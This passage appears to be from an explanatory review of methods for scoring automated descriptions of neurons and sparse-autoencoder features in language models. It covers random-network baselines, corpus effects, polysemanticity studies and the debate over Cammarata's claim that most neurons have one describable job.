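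The paper gives a similar example with a randomly initialized BERT and 300 film-review sentences. Some components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove most of the correlations. It wouldn't help in harder cases, such as the fuzzing scores from Pythia, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

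The proposed remedy is to compare a result with a null model, a system that lacks whatever the researcher claims to have found. The researcher runs the same analysis on the real network and on B randomized ones. If the real network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 randomized networks are enough to get below 0.05.

A null model in which the whole network is randomized tests whether the result depends on training at all. Re-randomizing only one block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned. A partly trained copy can show when during training the result appeared. The paper notes that some of these checks need only one extra run of the model, although a researcher testing automated descriptions would also have to write and score new descriptions.

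A description can be accurate even if its score doesn't beat a null model's. For example, "the word 'small'" accurately describes the feature in the random Pythia model. But such a score isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but restricted the SAE's training. In one baseline, they fixed the directions the SAE uses to rebuild activations at random values. In another, those directions could move, but their cosine similarity to the random starting values had to stay at least 0.8. In the third, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature fires, and trained only the thresholds and the output directions. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

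The first two baselines are weaker tests than they seem. An interpretability score depends on when a feature fires, and the SAE could still learn this in both baselines. The 0.8 limit also leaves a lot of room for a vector to move toward a target. For example, a vector made of 0.8 times the random direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular target has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target. The third baseline is the fairest comparison for descriptions of when a feature fires.

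### Settings that move the score

Two studies can also get different scores for reasons unrelated to the units or the descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues found that for simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw of activating excerpts accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus-8B, the choice of corpus accounted for 50% and the type of SAE for 11%.

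Some of the corpus effect is probably real, since a feature that responds to code will score poorly on Wikipedia. But this can't explain the difference between the Pile and C4, which are both corpora of general text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped less than chance would predict with the ten best on C4.

Reading the descriptions doesn't reveal the problem, because they stayed similar in meaning while the scores changed. The study used one scorer, one layer per model and at most 267 features per condition, so the percentages are approximate.

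### Baselines to report beside a score

Each of these comparisons can expose a different weakness:

| Baseline | What it means if the score is no better |
|---|---|
| Best rule that uses only positions, marks or order | The items may give away the answer |
| Descriptions swapped between units | The scorer isn't using the description |
| Token-lookup baseline | A table of tokens predicts the unit as well as the description does |
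| Same pipeline on a network with random weights | A score this high doesn't require training |

Chen's standard, which combines the first two, counts a score as evidence about a description only if it beats the best rule of that kind and falls to that rule's score or lower when the descriptions are swapped.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws of excerpts to measure noise. They suggest that at least half the variation in scores should come from lasting differences between units, and that the top-ranked units should overlap between draws at least twice as much as chance predicts. They also want papers to report the corpus, the explainer, the number of excerpts and how the excerpts were chosen.

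It would help to report comparisons with the random-weights baseline separately for units with low and high token entropy. Token neurons may never score above the baseline, even if the model depends on them, while a well-described topic neuron should exceed it easily. An average over both would depend mostly on how many of each the sample contained.

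## What the strongest examples leave out

A description written from top-activating examples is based on very little text. For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 saw at most 20 excerpts out of 50,000 or more. They came from the top of the neuron's activation range and from a single corpus, so the description may be wrong about weaker activations or other kinds of text. A wrong description could still score well above swapped descriptions and random networks, because those baselines don't test for either error.

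### The same unit in four corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the corpus can matter. They ran BERT, a 2018 model from Google, on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages used in a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT places a marker at the start of each sentence, and they used the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at this marker as a summary of the sentence. They called each of these numbers a neuron, an older and looser use of the word.

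For each neuron, the researchers collected the ten sentences with the highest activations in each dataset. In the Quora data, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, somebody took an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who had used only one of these datasets would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

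To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, those that most strongly activated a random direction in the same space, or sentences chosen at random, and the annotators didn't know which. Two people judged each set, and a pattern counted only if it appeared in at least three of the ten sentences.

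| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns for neurons covered 6.8 of the ten sentences on average, but neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The second average may come from only a few neurons. The paper refers to 25 neurons, but that is the sum of the counts for the four datasets, so these are probably 25 sets of sentences from fewer neurons.

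Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that the model uses that particular unit to represent anything.

### Why the pattern depends on the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, whose sentences occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset.

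BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours and resemble one another whether or not the direction means anything. Annotators also introduced some error. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, while another found 1.6.

A few unusual sentences also appear repeatedly. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most distant 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. Removing that 1%, or even the most distant 10%, didn't eliminate the illusion.

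Some neurons did follow the same trend in all four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In a single dataset, chance would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs. They found one for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single dataset but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce in four datasets at once. They call trends that hold in all the datasets global concepts and trends that hold in only one kind of text dataset-level concepts. A researcher who sees only the top examples from one corpus can't tell which kind a trend is.

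The result may not apply equally to MLP neurons, which have a separate activation at every token. The strongest examples for a neuron that fires on "held" should contain "held" in any corpus where the word is common. The choice of corpus probably affects topic neurons more. In a corpus of recipes, a law neuron's strongest excerpts might be food-safety rules, and the explainer would describe those. SAE features may be more stable, since van der Ben and colleagues found that the features' descriptions stayed similar in meaning while the scores changed.

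### Testing a description in both directions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's best descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons on text chosen to expose errors. They drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8. The test had two parts:

- GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and wrote a sentence around each. The neuron should fire on all of them.
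- The researchers searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron did fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each fitted the description. All of them should fit.

They counted any activation above zero as firing. This test produced the precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 mentioned earlier. The F1 score averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons.

The simulation score did not predict which of these descriptions were reliable. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, although a correlation is hard to detect when every score is above 0.8. Huang and colleagues point out that random excerpts rarely contain the words that a description wrongly includes, which was also the problem with the "don't stop" neuron.

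The recall figure depends on how many sentences of each kind the test contains, so it isn't the share of firings that a description would cover in ordinary text.

Descriptions based on form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others. This suggests an explainer is more likely to be right when the trigger is visible in the text, although the study didn't sort neurons into token and topic neurons.

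Huang and colleagues also inspected 100 descriptions that missed some of their neurons' activations. In at least six cases, the missed words were opposites of the ones described. GPT-4 wrote that one neuron responds to small or minor changes, but the neuron activated similarly for words such as "major" and "drastic". In most of the other cases, the missed words were unrelated to the description but had something in common with each other, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

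### A neuron for more than days of the week

GPT-4 described another neuron as responding to "days of the week". The errors show that the preceding word matters:

| Text | Fits the description? | Does the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|
| A day of the week after "on" | Yes | Yes |
| "Thursday is usually reserved for…" | Yes | No |
| "Google" or "Facebook" after "on" | No | Yes |

The description includes days in positions where the neuron does not fire, and it leaves out the websites. "A day or website name straight after 'on'" would be more accurate but still incomplete, since the neuron also fired on "Wednesday" after "every".

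Top-activating examples would make this mistake easy. If most of them contain phrases like "on Monday", the day is the obvious thing they share, and nothing in them shows that the same day without "on" would not activate the neuron. Detection with random excerpts would probably not reveal the error either.

Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's release contain the phrase "related to". Another common form names a general category and then a specific one, such as sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods". It isn't clear whether a neuron described this way should fire on a question mark.

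### Replacing a neuron's activation

A neuron can fire on a concept without the model using that neuron to represent it. Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses a neuron this way by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, inserting its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The score is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer.

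They applied this test to groups of neurons with similar descriptions. The groups covered numbers, verbs, places, people's names, time expressions and plurals, with two tasks for each and 256 pairs of prompts per task. They compared three ways of choosing which neurons to swap:

| Neurons chosen by | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| Random draw | Lowest |
| GPT-4's descriptions and their scores | About the same as random, except for numbers |
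| Measured correlation with the relevant words | Much higher |

For numbers, the descriptions did better than a random draw but far worse than the measured correlations. The correlation method had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts. Still, its results show that the layers contained neurons that mattered for these tasks and that the descriptions mostly failed to identify them.

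The researchers found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer, but this is weaker evidence against the descriptions because other neurons may carry the same information. In the first layer, they had to swap the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations, or about 1,280, to produce 80% of the effect. Later studies found much smaller groups that matter, but they selected neurons by their effects instead of their descriptions. Arora and colleagues, for example, identified roughly 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B.

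### Several descriptions for one neuron

To produce its separate descriptions, *NeuronScope* (January 2026) first uses GPT-4o to draft broad descriptions from web pages and chat logs that strongly activate the neuron, and then to split them into single conditions. A clustering program groups similar conditions and picks the most central one in each group. GPT-4o rewrites each of these for up to five rounds, proposing eight versions a round, and the pipeline selects the version with the highest simulation score.

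The aim is to separate the activating text by trigger, but the program clusters draft descriptions of the text, not the text itself. A trigger that no draft mentions is likely to be missing from the final descriptions.

The table averages the results over the four layers tested in each model:

| Model | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting | Clusters per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 4.9 |
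| Gemma-2-2B | 0.53 | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 2.3 |

Both columns of scores use the same number of descriptions per neuron, so the comparison shows what rewriting adds, not whether several descriptions are better than one. Some of the gain may be luck, because each final description is the best of up to 40 candidates, and the paper appears to report scores on the same validation text it used to choose them. The study used the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, which may not be typical.

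The number of clusters also doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, Choi and colleagues' single-description method named several American university towns, including Corvallis, Pullman and Rolla. *NeuronScope* gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and any town in the world in any language. Each description is contained in the next, so they aren't three separate triggers. They also lead to different predictions about a sentence that mentions Naples, so a researcher would still have to find out which is right.

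Rewriting can also make a description too specific. Choi and colleagues' method linked neuron 12241 in layer 10 to words such as "series", "combo" and "succession". One of *NeuronScope*'s final descriptions limits "combo" to the pairing of "rabadon" and "void staff", two items from a video game. That limit probably comes from a single excerpt, and it would exclude every other use of the word.

### Five clusters of text

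*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that sorts 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activation range into five clusters by meaning, then has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe the 20 strongest excerpts in each. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

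Several choices make PRISM less suitable for token neurons. It ranks 512-token excerpts by average activation, so a topic neuron that stays at 4 throughout scores 4, while a token neuron that reaches 8 once and is otherwise zero scores 0.016. PRISM also prompts Gemini to look for overarching concepts and not to quote words from the text, which discourages a description such as "the word 'held'". And because PRISM always makes five clusters, a neuron that fires on every "held" would probably get five descriptions of the subjects around the word and so look polysemantic.

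To score a description, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the AUROC for telling these texts from random ones by the neuron's average activation. The researchers tested 60 GPT-2 XL neurons and included a control with descriptions taken from other neurons:

| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

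The best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85, while OpenAI's single descriptions scored 0.64. Having five attempts is a considerable advantage in itself, since the best of five irrelevant descriptions scored 0.65. PRISM's best description is still well above this control, but its average description is no better than OpenAI's, which suggests that many of the five don't identify a real trigger.

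On neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PRISM's best descriptions scored 0.71 and its average ones 0.52. Single descriptions from another method scored 0.55. The paper reports no control with random descriptions for this model, so it is unclear how much of the 0.71 comes from having five attempts.

Neither *NeuronScope* nor *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports the combined precision and recall of a neuron's descriptions. Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times in a corpus: 600 on citations, 300 on Korean text and 100 on various other words.

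| Descriptions | Predicted firings | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 700 | 600 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Citations, Korean text | 1,050 | 900 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Citations, Korean text, formal writing | 200,000 | 980 | 0.005 | 0.98 |

The second description is an improvement, but the third makes the set useless. A score based on the best description in each set could be the same in all three rows, because every set includes "citations."

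### Separating the kinds of failure

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures so that a low score shows what has gone wrong:

- **Clarity** asks whether new text written from the description activates the unit more than random text does.
- **Responsiveness** asks the same about natural text. A language model rates how clearly each excerpt expresses the concept, and the researchers discard the doubtful ones.
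- **Purity** uses the same ratings to ask whether the unit's strong activations occur only on the described concept.
- **Faithfulness** asks whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUROC − 1|. The score is 0.80 if text that fits the description has the higher activation in 90% of pairs, and also if it does in only 10%, so the measure works for a neuron's negative pole as well.

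The paper gives examples of different failures:

| Problem | Low scores |
|---|---|
| The unit responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but the description is just "belt" | Clarity |
| The unit responds to "each" and to many unrelated words | Clarity and purity |
| The description names the main trigger but omits others | Purity |
| The description is too broad | Responsiveness and purity |

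In the first case, the description looks right on natural text because the idiom always contains "belt". But new text about belts will mostly be about clothing, which does not activate the unit.

Puri and colleagues applied these measures to Choi and colleagues' descriptions of 1,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. This extends Huang and colleagues' main finding from GPT-2 XL to a newer model. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions had much higher responsiveness and purity, but the team had an advantage because it had used *FADE* to improve its prompts.

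Showing the explainer more examples helped only a little. For neurons in Gemma-2-2B, increasing the number of activating samples from 5 to 50 raised clarity from 0.63 to 0.69 and purity from 0.59 to 0.62.

Faithfulness was about 0.01 for Gemma's neurons, compared with about 0.16 for SAE features. The comparison is unfair to neurons because the researchers multiplied a neuron's existing activation by various factors but scaled an SAE feature from the highest activation they had observed. If a neuron's activation is near zero on random text, multiplying it by ten still leaves it near zero.

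### Weak activations

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tests weaker activations by repeating the procedure on GPT-2 XL with excerpts from each quarter of a neuron's activation range. The best of five descriptions scored 0.85 with excerpts from the top quarter, the same as with the top 1%. With excerpts from the bottom quarter, it scored 0.69, close to the 0.65 for descriptions taken from other neurons.

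The paper concludes that description quality rises with activation strength. But a description scores well only if text that fits it activates the neuron more than random text does, so an accurate description of text that barely activates the neuron should score below 0.50. The test therefore can't show whether weak activations follow a pattern that a description could capture.

A better test would have a simulator predict moderate activations from a corpus that the explainer wasn't given. As a control, the simulator would also make predictions using the same number of descriptions of other neurons. None of these studies reports such a test. *FADE* comes closest, because it samples natural text from lower parts of the activation range as well as the top, but it doesn't score the weaker activations separately.

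Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, give a reason to expect such a test would find something. They compared the activations of units in Gemma-2-2B, which are components of a layer's hidden vector rather than MLP neurons, on news about world affairs, sports, business and science. Some units had almost the same range of activations for all four subjects, while others had partly or clearly separate ranges.

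They measured this separation on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for no overlap. The average on the news data was 0.37 for the model's own units and 0.65 to 0.71 for SAE features. For most of the model's own units, the distributions for different subjects therefore overlap considerably but not completely.

If an MLP neuron behaved the same way, its activation might be around 10 on sports reports and around 6 on business reports. The 20 strongest excerpts would all be about sports, so the explainer's input would include no business reports. A simulator given the description "sports" would then predict zero activation on business reports, even though the neuron's activation there is more than half its maximum.

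## How many neurons have one describable job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's 2023 neuron study, published a far more optimistic estimate of how many neurons people can describe. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the last 2% to 4%.

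The 2023 study counted 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata also went back to that model and, judging from a random sample of 500 neurons, now thinks about 70% have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

These estimates challenge the main reason for studying SAE features instead of neurons. Many researchers, including Cammarata, had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron when they run short of neurons. Cammarata now thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts either came to respond to related concepts as they learned, or were studied with tools that hide what the examples have in common. He presents this as a working hypothesis and calls the Qwen3 audits preliminary.

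### Why the percentages aren't comparable

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| What counts | A description predicts the activations well | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a mostly favourable review of the essay, points out that going from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like improvement. The two GPT-2 XL figures show this most clearly. The model's weights are the same as they were in 2023, so the whole difference comes from how researchers examined the neurons and what they counted. The sample isn't the problem, since 500 random neurons give a margin of error of only about four percentage points.

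In 2023, a neuron counted as interpreted if a simulator could predict its activations from the description. The 1.7% comes to about 5,200 neurons, roughly five times as many as scored at least 0.8, so that figure already reflects a loose version of the test. A neuron with one clear job could still fail, because even a perfect description of a topic can get a low simulation score. Such a neuron would count as uninterpreted in 2023 but as having one main meaning in 2026.

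The share of neurons with one job also depends on whether we count whole neurons or poles, meaning a neuron's positive and negative activations taken separately. A neuron with positive activations on law and negative ones on cooking has two jobs, but each of its poles has one. If 90% of poles have one job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one job at each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated.

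### Where one job ends

Cammarata says the share of neurons with one describable job also depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations the researcher examines. One neuron he describes responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of that era. Another responds to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him.

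The cut-off for which activations count can change the result a lot. Suppose the Titanic neuron fires 1,000 times in a corpus. In 100 cases the text is about the Titanic and the activation is about 10, and in the other 900 the text is about other voyages and the activation is about 2. A researcher who keeps activations above half the maximum gets only text about the Titanic. One who keeps the strongest half of the firings gets 500, of which 400 are about other voyages. Cammarata prefers not to impose one standard on all neurons, because he thinks each neuron's own range of activations is informative. When he counted only strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of the units weren't arbitrary mixtures, but he warns that these samples were small.

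Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Cammarata thinks it matters little whether, say, closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. He considers it more important to know why they share a neuron. That is a fair point about how networks learn, but an automated description has to predict when the neuron fires, and one that names only the neuron's main job will miss the related ones.

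### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata calls the way a neuron gains additional triggers "recursive generalization". The neuron starts with one trigger, and training adds others that resemble triggers it already has. In his example, a neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

Each step is easy to follow, but the steps are of different kinds. The letters "iy" and the abbreviation "diy" share a spelling, while "diy" and "do it yourself" share a meaning. The first and last triggers share neither. The finished neuron could therefore be doing several things, which new text would separate:

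| Test text | Fires if it detects "iy" | Fires if it detects the idea | Fires if it stores all three strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Riyadh" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "a diy shop" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "do it yourself" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "she tiled the bathroom without a builder" | No | Yes | No |

The neuron in the last column would still be a pattern matcher, since a list of three strings predicts when it fires. Similarity of meaning would explain why "do it yourself" is on the list, but the neuron wouldn't respond to the same idea in other words. It could also be a mixture, firing on both "Riyadh" and the bathroom sentence, though Cammarata would probably call that one job with offshoots. Someone who had only the label "home improvement" wouldn't expect the neuron to fire on "Riyadh".

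The claim about how neurons grow is easier to test than the claim about how many jobs they have. A researcher can check, using copies of a model saved throughout training, whether each new trigger appeared after one it resembles. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A neuron that acquired "diy" and Korean text at the same time would count against the claim and would fit superposition, or Bricken and colleagues' toy example of a neuron with two unrelated triggers.

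### "pr" in Base64 and Bengali

A second example, which thezvi quotes from the essay, comes from a frontier language model. The neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses containing Base64 strings (data encoded as letters, digits and a few symbols) and on some Bengali. Cammarata, who thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both.

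"Print", "prince" and "problem" all start with "pr" but have no common meaning, so the neuron seems to detect a spelling pattern that isn't visible in the raw Base64 text. An explainer that couldn't decode Base64 would describe the neuron vaguely or list three unrelated triggers.

The decoding alone is limited evidence that the model has worked out what the strings contain. Base64 turns each block of three characters into four, so a lower-case word that starts with "pr" at the beginning of a block always becomes a string that starts with "cHJ". For example, "print" becomes "cHJpbnQ=". A neuron could learn the string "cHJ" just as it learns any other token or phrase. But adding one "x" in front of "print" changes the result to "eHByaW50", and adding two changes it to "eHhwcmludA==". A neuron that fires on all three versions, and not on similar strings without "pr", would be much better evidence.

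The neuron could also be responding to either the pronunciation of the Bengali or its English translation. "Proshno" begins with the sound "pr" but means "question", while "shomossha" means "problem" but doesn't contain the sound. The neuron should fire on "proshno" if it responds to pronunciation and on "shomossha" if it responds to the translation. In the second case, its theme would be the spelling of an English word that isn't in the text.

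### Themes invented after the fact

A person who looks long enough at a list of unrelated things can often find something they share. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things, then reveals that all of them are manufactured in Italy. The example is meant to show that an apparent jumble can have a hidden order, but Italy produces so many kinds of goods that the same theme would fit almost any list of products.

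To test the theme, a researcher would write it down and then choose examples that weren't on the list. The imaginary neuron should fire on Italian violins and espresso machines, but not on German sports cars or kiwifruit from New Zealand. If it fires on the cars and kiwifruit too, it isn't responding to the Italian theme.

A second test measures how easily the judge finds themes. The researcher mixes excerpts from several neurons into false sets and asks for the one job that each set has in common. If the judge finds a job for a fraction f of the false sets, and always recognizes a real one, then

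share reported = s + (1 − s) × f

where s is the true share with one job. A reported share of 90% would mean a true share of 87.5% if f is 0.2, but only 75% if f is 0.6. The judge must not know which sets are false.

A random direction in the network can also have coherent examples, so false sets can't show whether neurons are special. In BERT, annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. Testing whether neurons are the network's natural units therefore requires random directions as a control, as well as false sets.

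The essay's best-known case has passed something like the first test. A neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image model, fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had used it as a standard example of polysemanticity since 2020, but Cammarata now thinks the common element is a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These near misses are useful evidence, especially if Cammarata predicted them before checking.

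He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a weaker claim than calling it a V detector. Comparing the neuron's response to a plain V with its response to a cat could test whether the shape is enough.

### Tests in the companion paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) is the technical companion to the essay, and Cammarata is a co-author. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and used a different criterion. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, then grouped these circuits into modes. A mode is a set of occasions on which the neuron plays a similar part in the computation.

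Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. This finding concerns a majority of neurons and is based on what they do in the network, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 90% figure. Some neurons were also reported to be genuinely polysemantic.

The paper's tests of descriptions are closer to the methods in earlier sections. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, and the researchers then used it in three ways:

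- A judge decided from the description whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulator predicted the strong activations token by token. When the researchers used these predictions in place of a switched-off neuron, they repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
- A language model wrote new text from the description. Some of it activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

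The first result is the weakest, because random text rarely exposes a description that is too broad. The second is harder to achieve with a vague label, but it covers only strong activations. It is harder because the simulator has to get individual tokens roughly right and the score reflects what matters to the model's predictions. The third shows that the description includes at least one strong trigger for the neuron, but it could omit others.

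Tigges and colleagues argue for concentrating on strong activations. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the model's selected experts and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by just 2.9%. If the weak activations contribute so little, a description that ignores them leaves out little of importance.

This may be less true of other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the result comes from one model, in which the researchers left one always-active expert untouched. The pseudonymous author allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each needed per token. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, though the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. These measurements don't show how many jobs a neuron has, but they suggest that in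 some models, descriptions of only the strongest few per cent of activations would leave out a good deal that affects the predictions.

### Counting jobs by output

A neuron can respond to two unrelated topics and still have only one effect on the model's prediction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 makes the token "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

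This neuron seems polysemantic if judged by its inputs, since hacking tools and the New Testament have little in common, but its output has one job, which is to add "John". Choi and colleagues' automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". The neuron adds "John" only when its activation is negative, so a pipeline that ignored negative activations would miss this job.

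Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is evidence from outside Goodfire that neurons are more orderly than their top-activating examples suggest. But a neuron always adds the same output vector, scaled up or down and sometimes reversed, so its output is bound to be more uniform than its inputs. The 1% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a short description would predict when neurons fire.

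Cammarata ran into a similar problem with the Titanic neuron. Some of its activations looked unrelated to ships, but many of them came right before the word "boat". His tool had evaluated each activation using only the text before it. An explainer might avoid some of these errors if its excerpts continued past the active token, or if it were also given the tokens that the neuron makes more likely.

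### A complete account

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one main job. Hindustan Times reports his concern that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron that recognizes pointed shapes might contribute to an AI takeover whenever a representation of socks is also active, and neither description would hint at this.

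The number of possible combinations makes the problem worse. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, and a combination of interest might involve dozens of neurons. Describing each neuron separately also doesn't reveal what its rare, weak or unnoticed activations are for.

Cammarata hopes that understanding will accumulate. In passages that thezvi quotes, he compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle, where each placed piece limits where the others can go. He thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than looking for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller mechanisms. If a neuron labeled as detecting pointed objects regularly fed into planning, researchers could discover this by tracing its connections, even though the label omits it. He calls it highly speculative to think that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

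### Whose fault a bad description is

According to the essay, a neuron often looks polysemantic because of bad tools or bad explanations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a system to tell such causes apart. They used 16,384 SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B rather than neurons, but say that the parts of the system that assess descriptions and trace failures also apply to neurons.

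For each feature, three different language models wrote descriptions, and each description received fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. A person then worked through three questions:

1. Do two similar features divide one concept arbitrarily? One fired on words that start with "sta", except "state", which had a feature of its own.
2. Does any description fit the activating examples?
3. If not, did the explainers miss a surface pattern or a wider context, or do the examples have nothing in common?

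Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours judging features, and a classifier extended their judgments to the full set:

| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern in the examples | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Explainers missed a surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Explainers missed a wider context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
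| Concept divided arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three put far more of the blame on the features than on the explainers. The two middle rows correspond roughly to bad descriptions of token units and topic units, and the experts disagreed strongly about these. One said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones.

These totals are rough because each expert reached a final verdict on only about 100 features by hand, and the classifier supplied the rest. Kim and colleagues compared both kinds of verdict with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The average F1 score across the five categories was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own verdicts but only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's.

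None of the five verdicts is that the metric is at fault, though the study did find a problem with it. When Kim and colleagues assigned verdicts from the scores alone, 58% of the features that the reference set marked as having no coherent pattern were classed as well explained. The experts caught most of these errors.

A researcher can test the metric more directly by keeping the neuron and its description the same and changing only the scorer, as Choi and colleagues did with their two simulators. Changing only the description tests the explainer. If one description of a neuron fails and another scores well, as with their "stab" neuron, the failure clearly came from the explainer.

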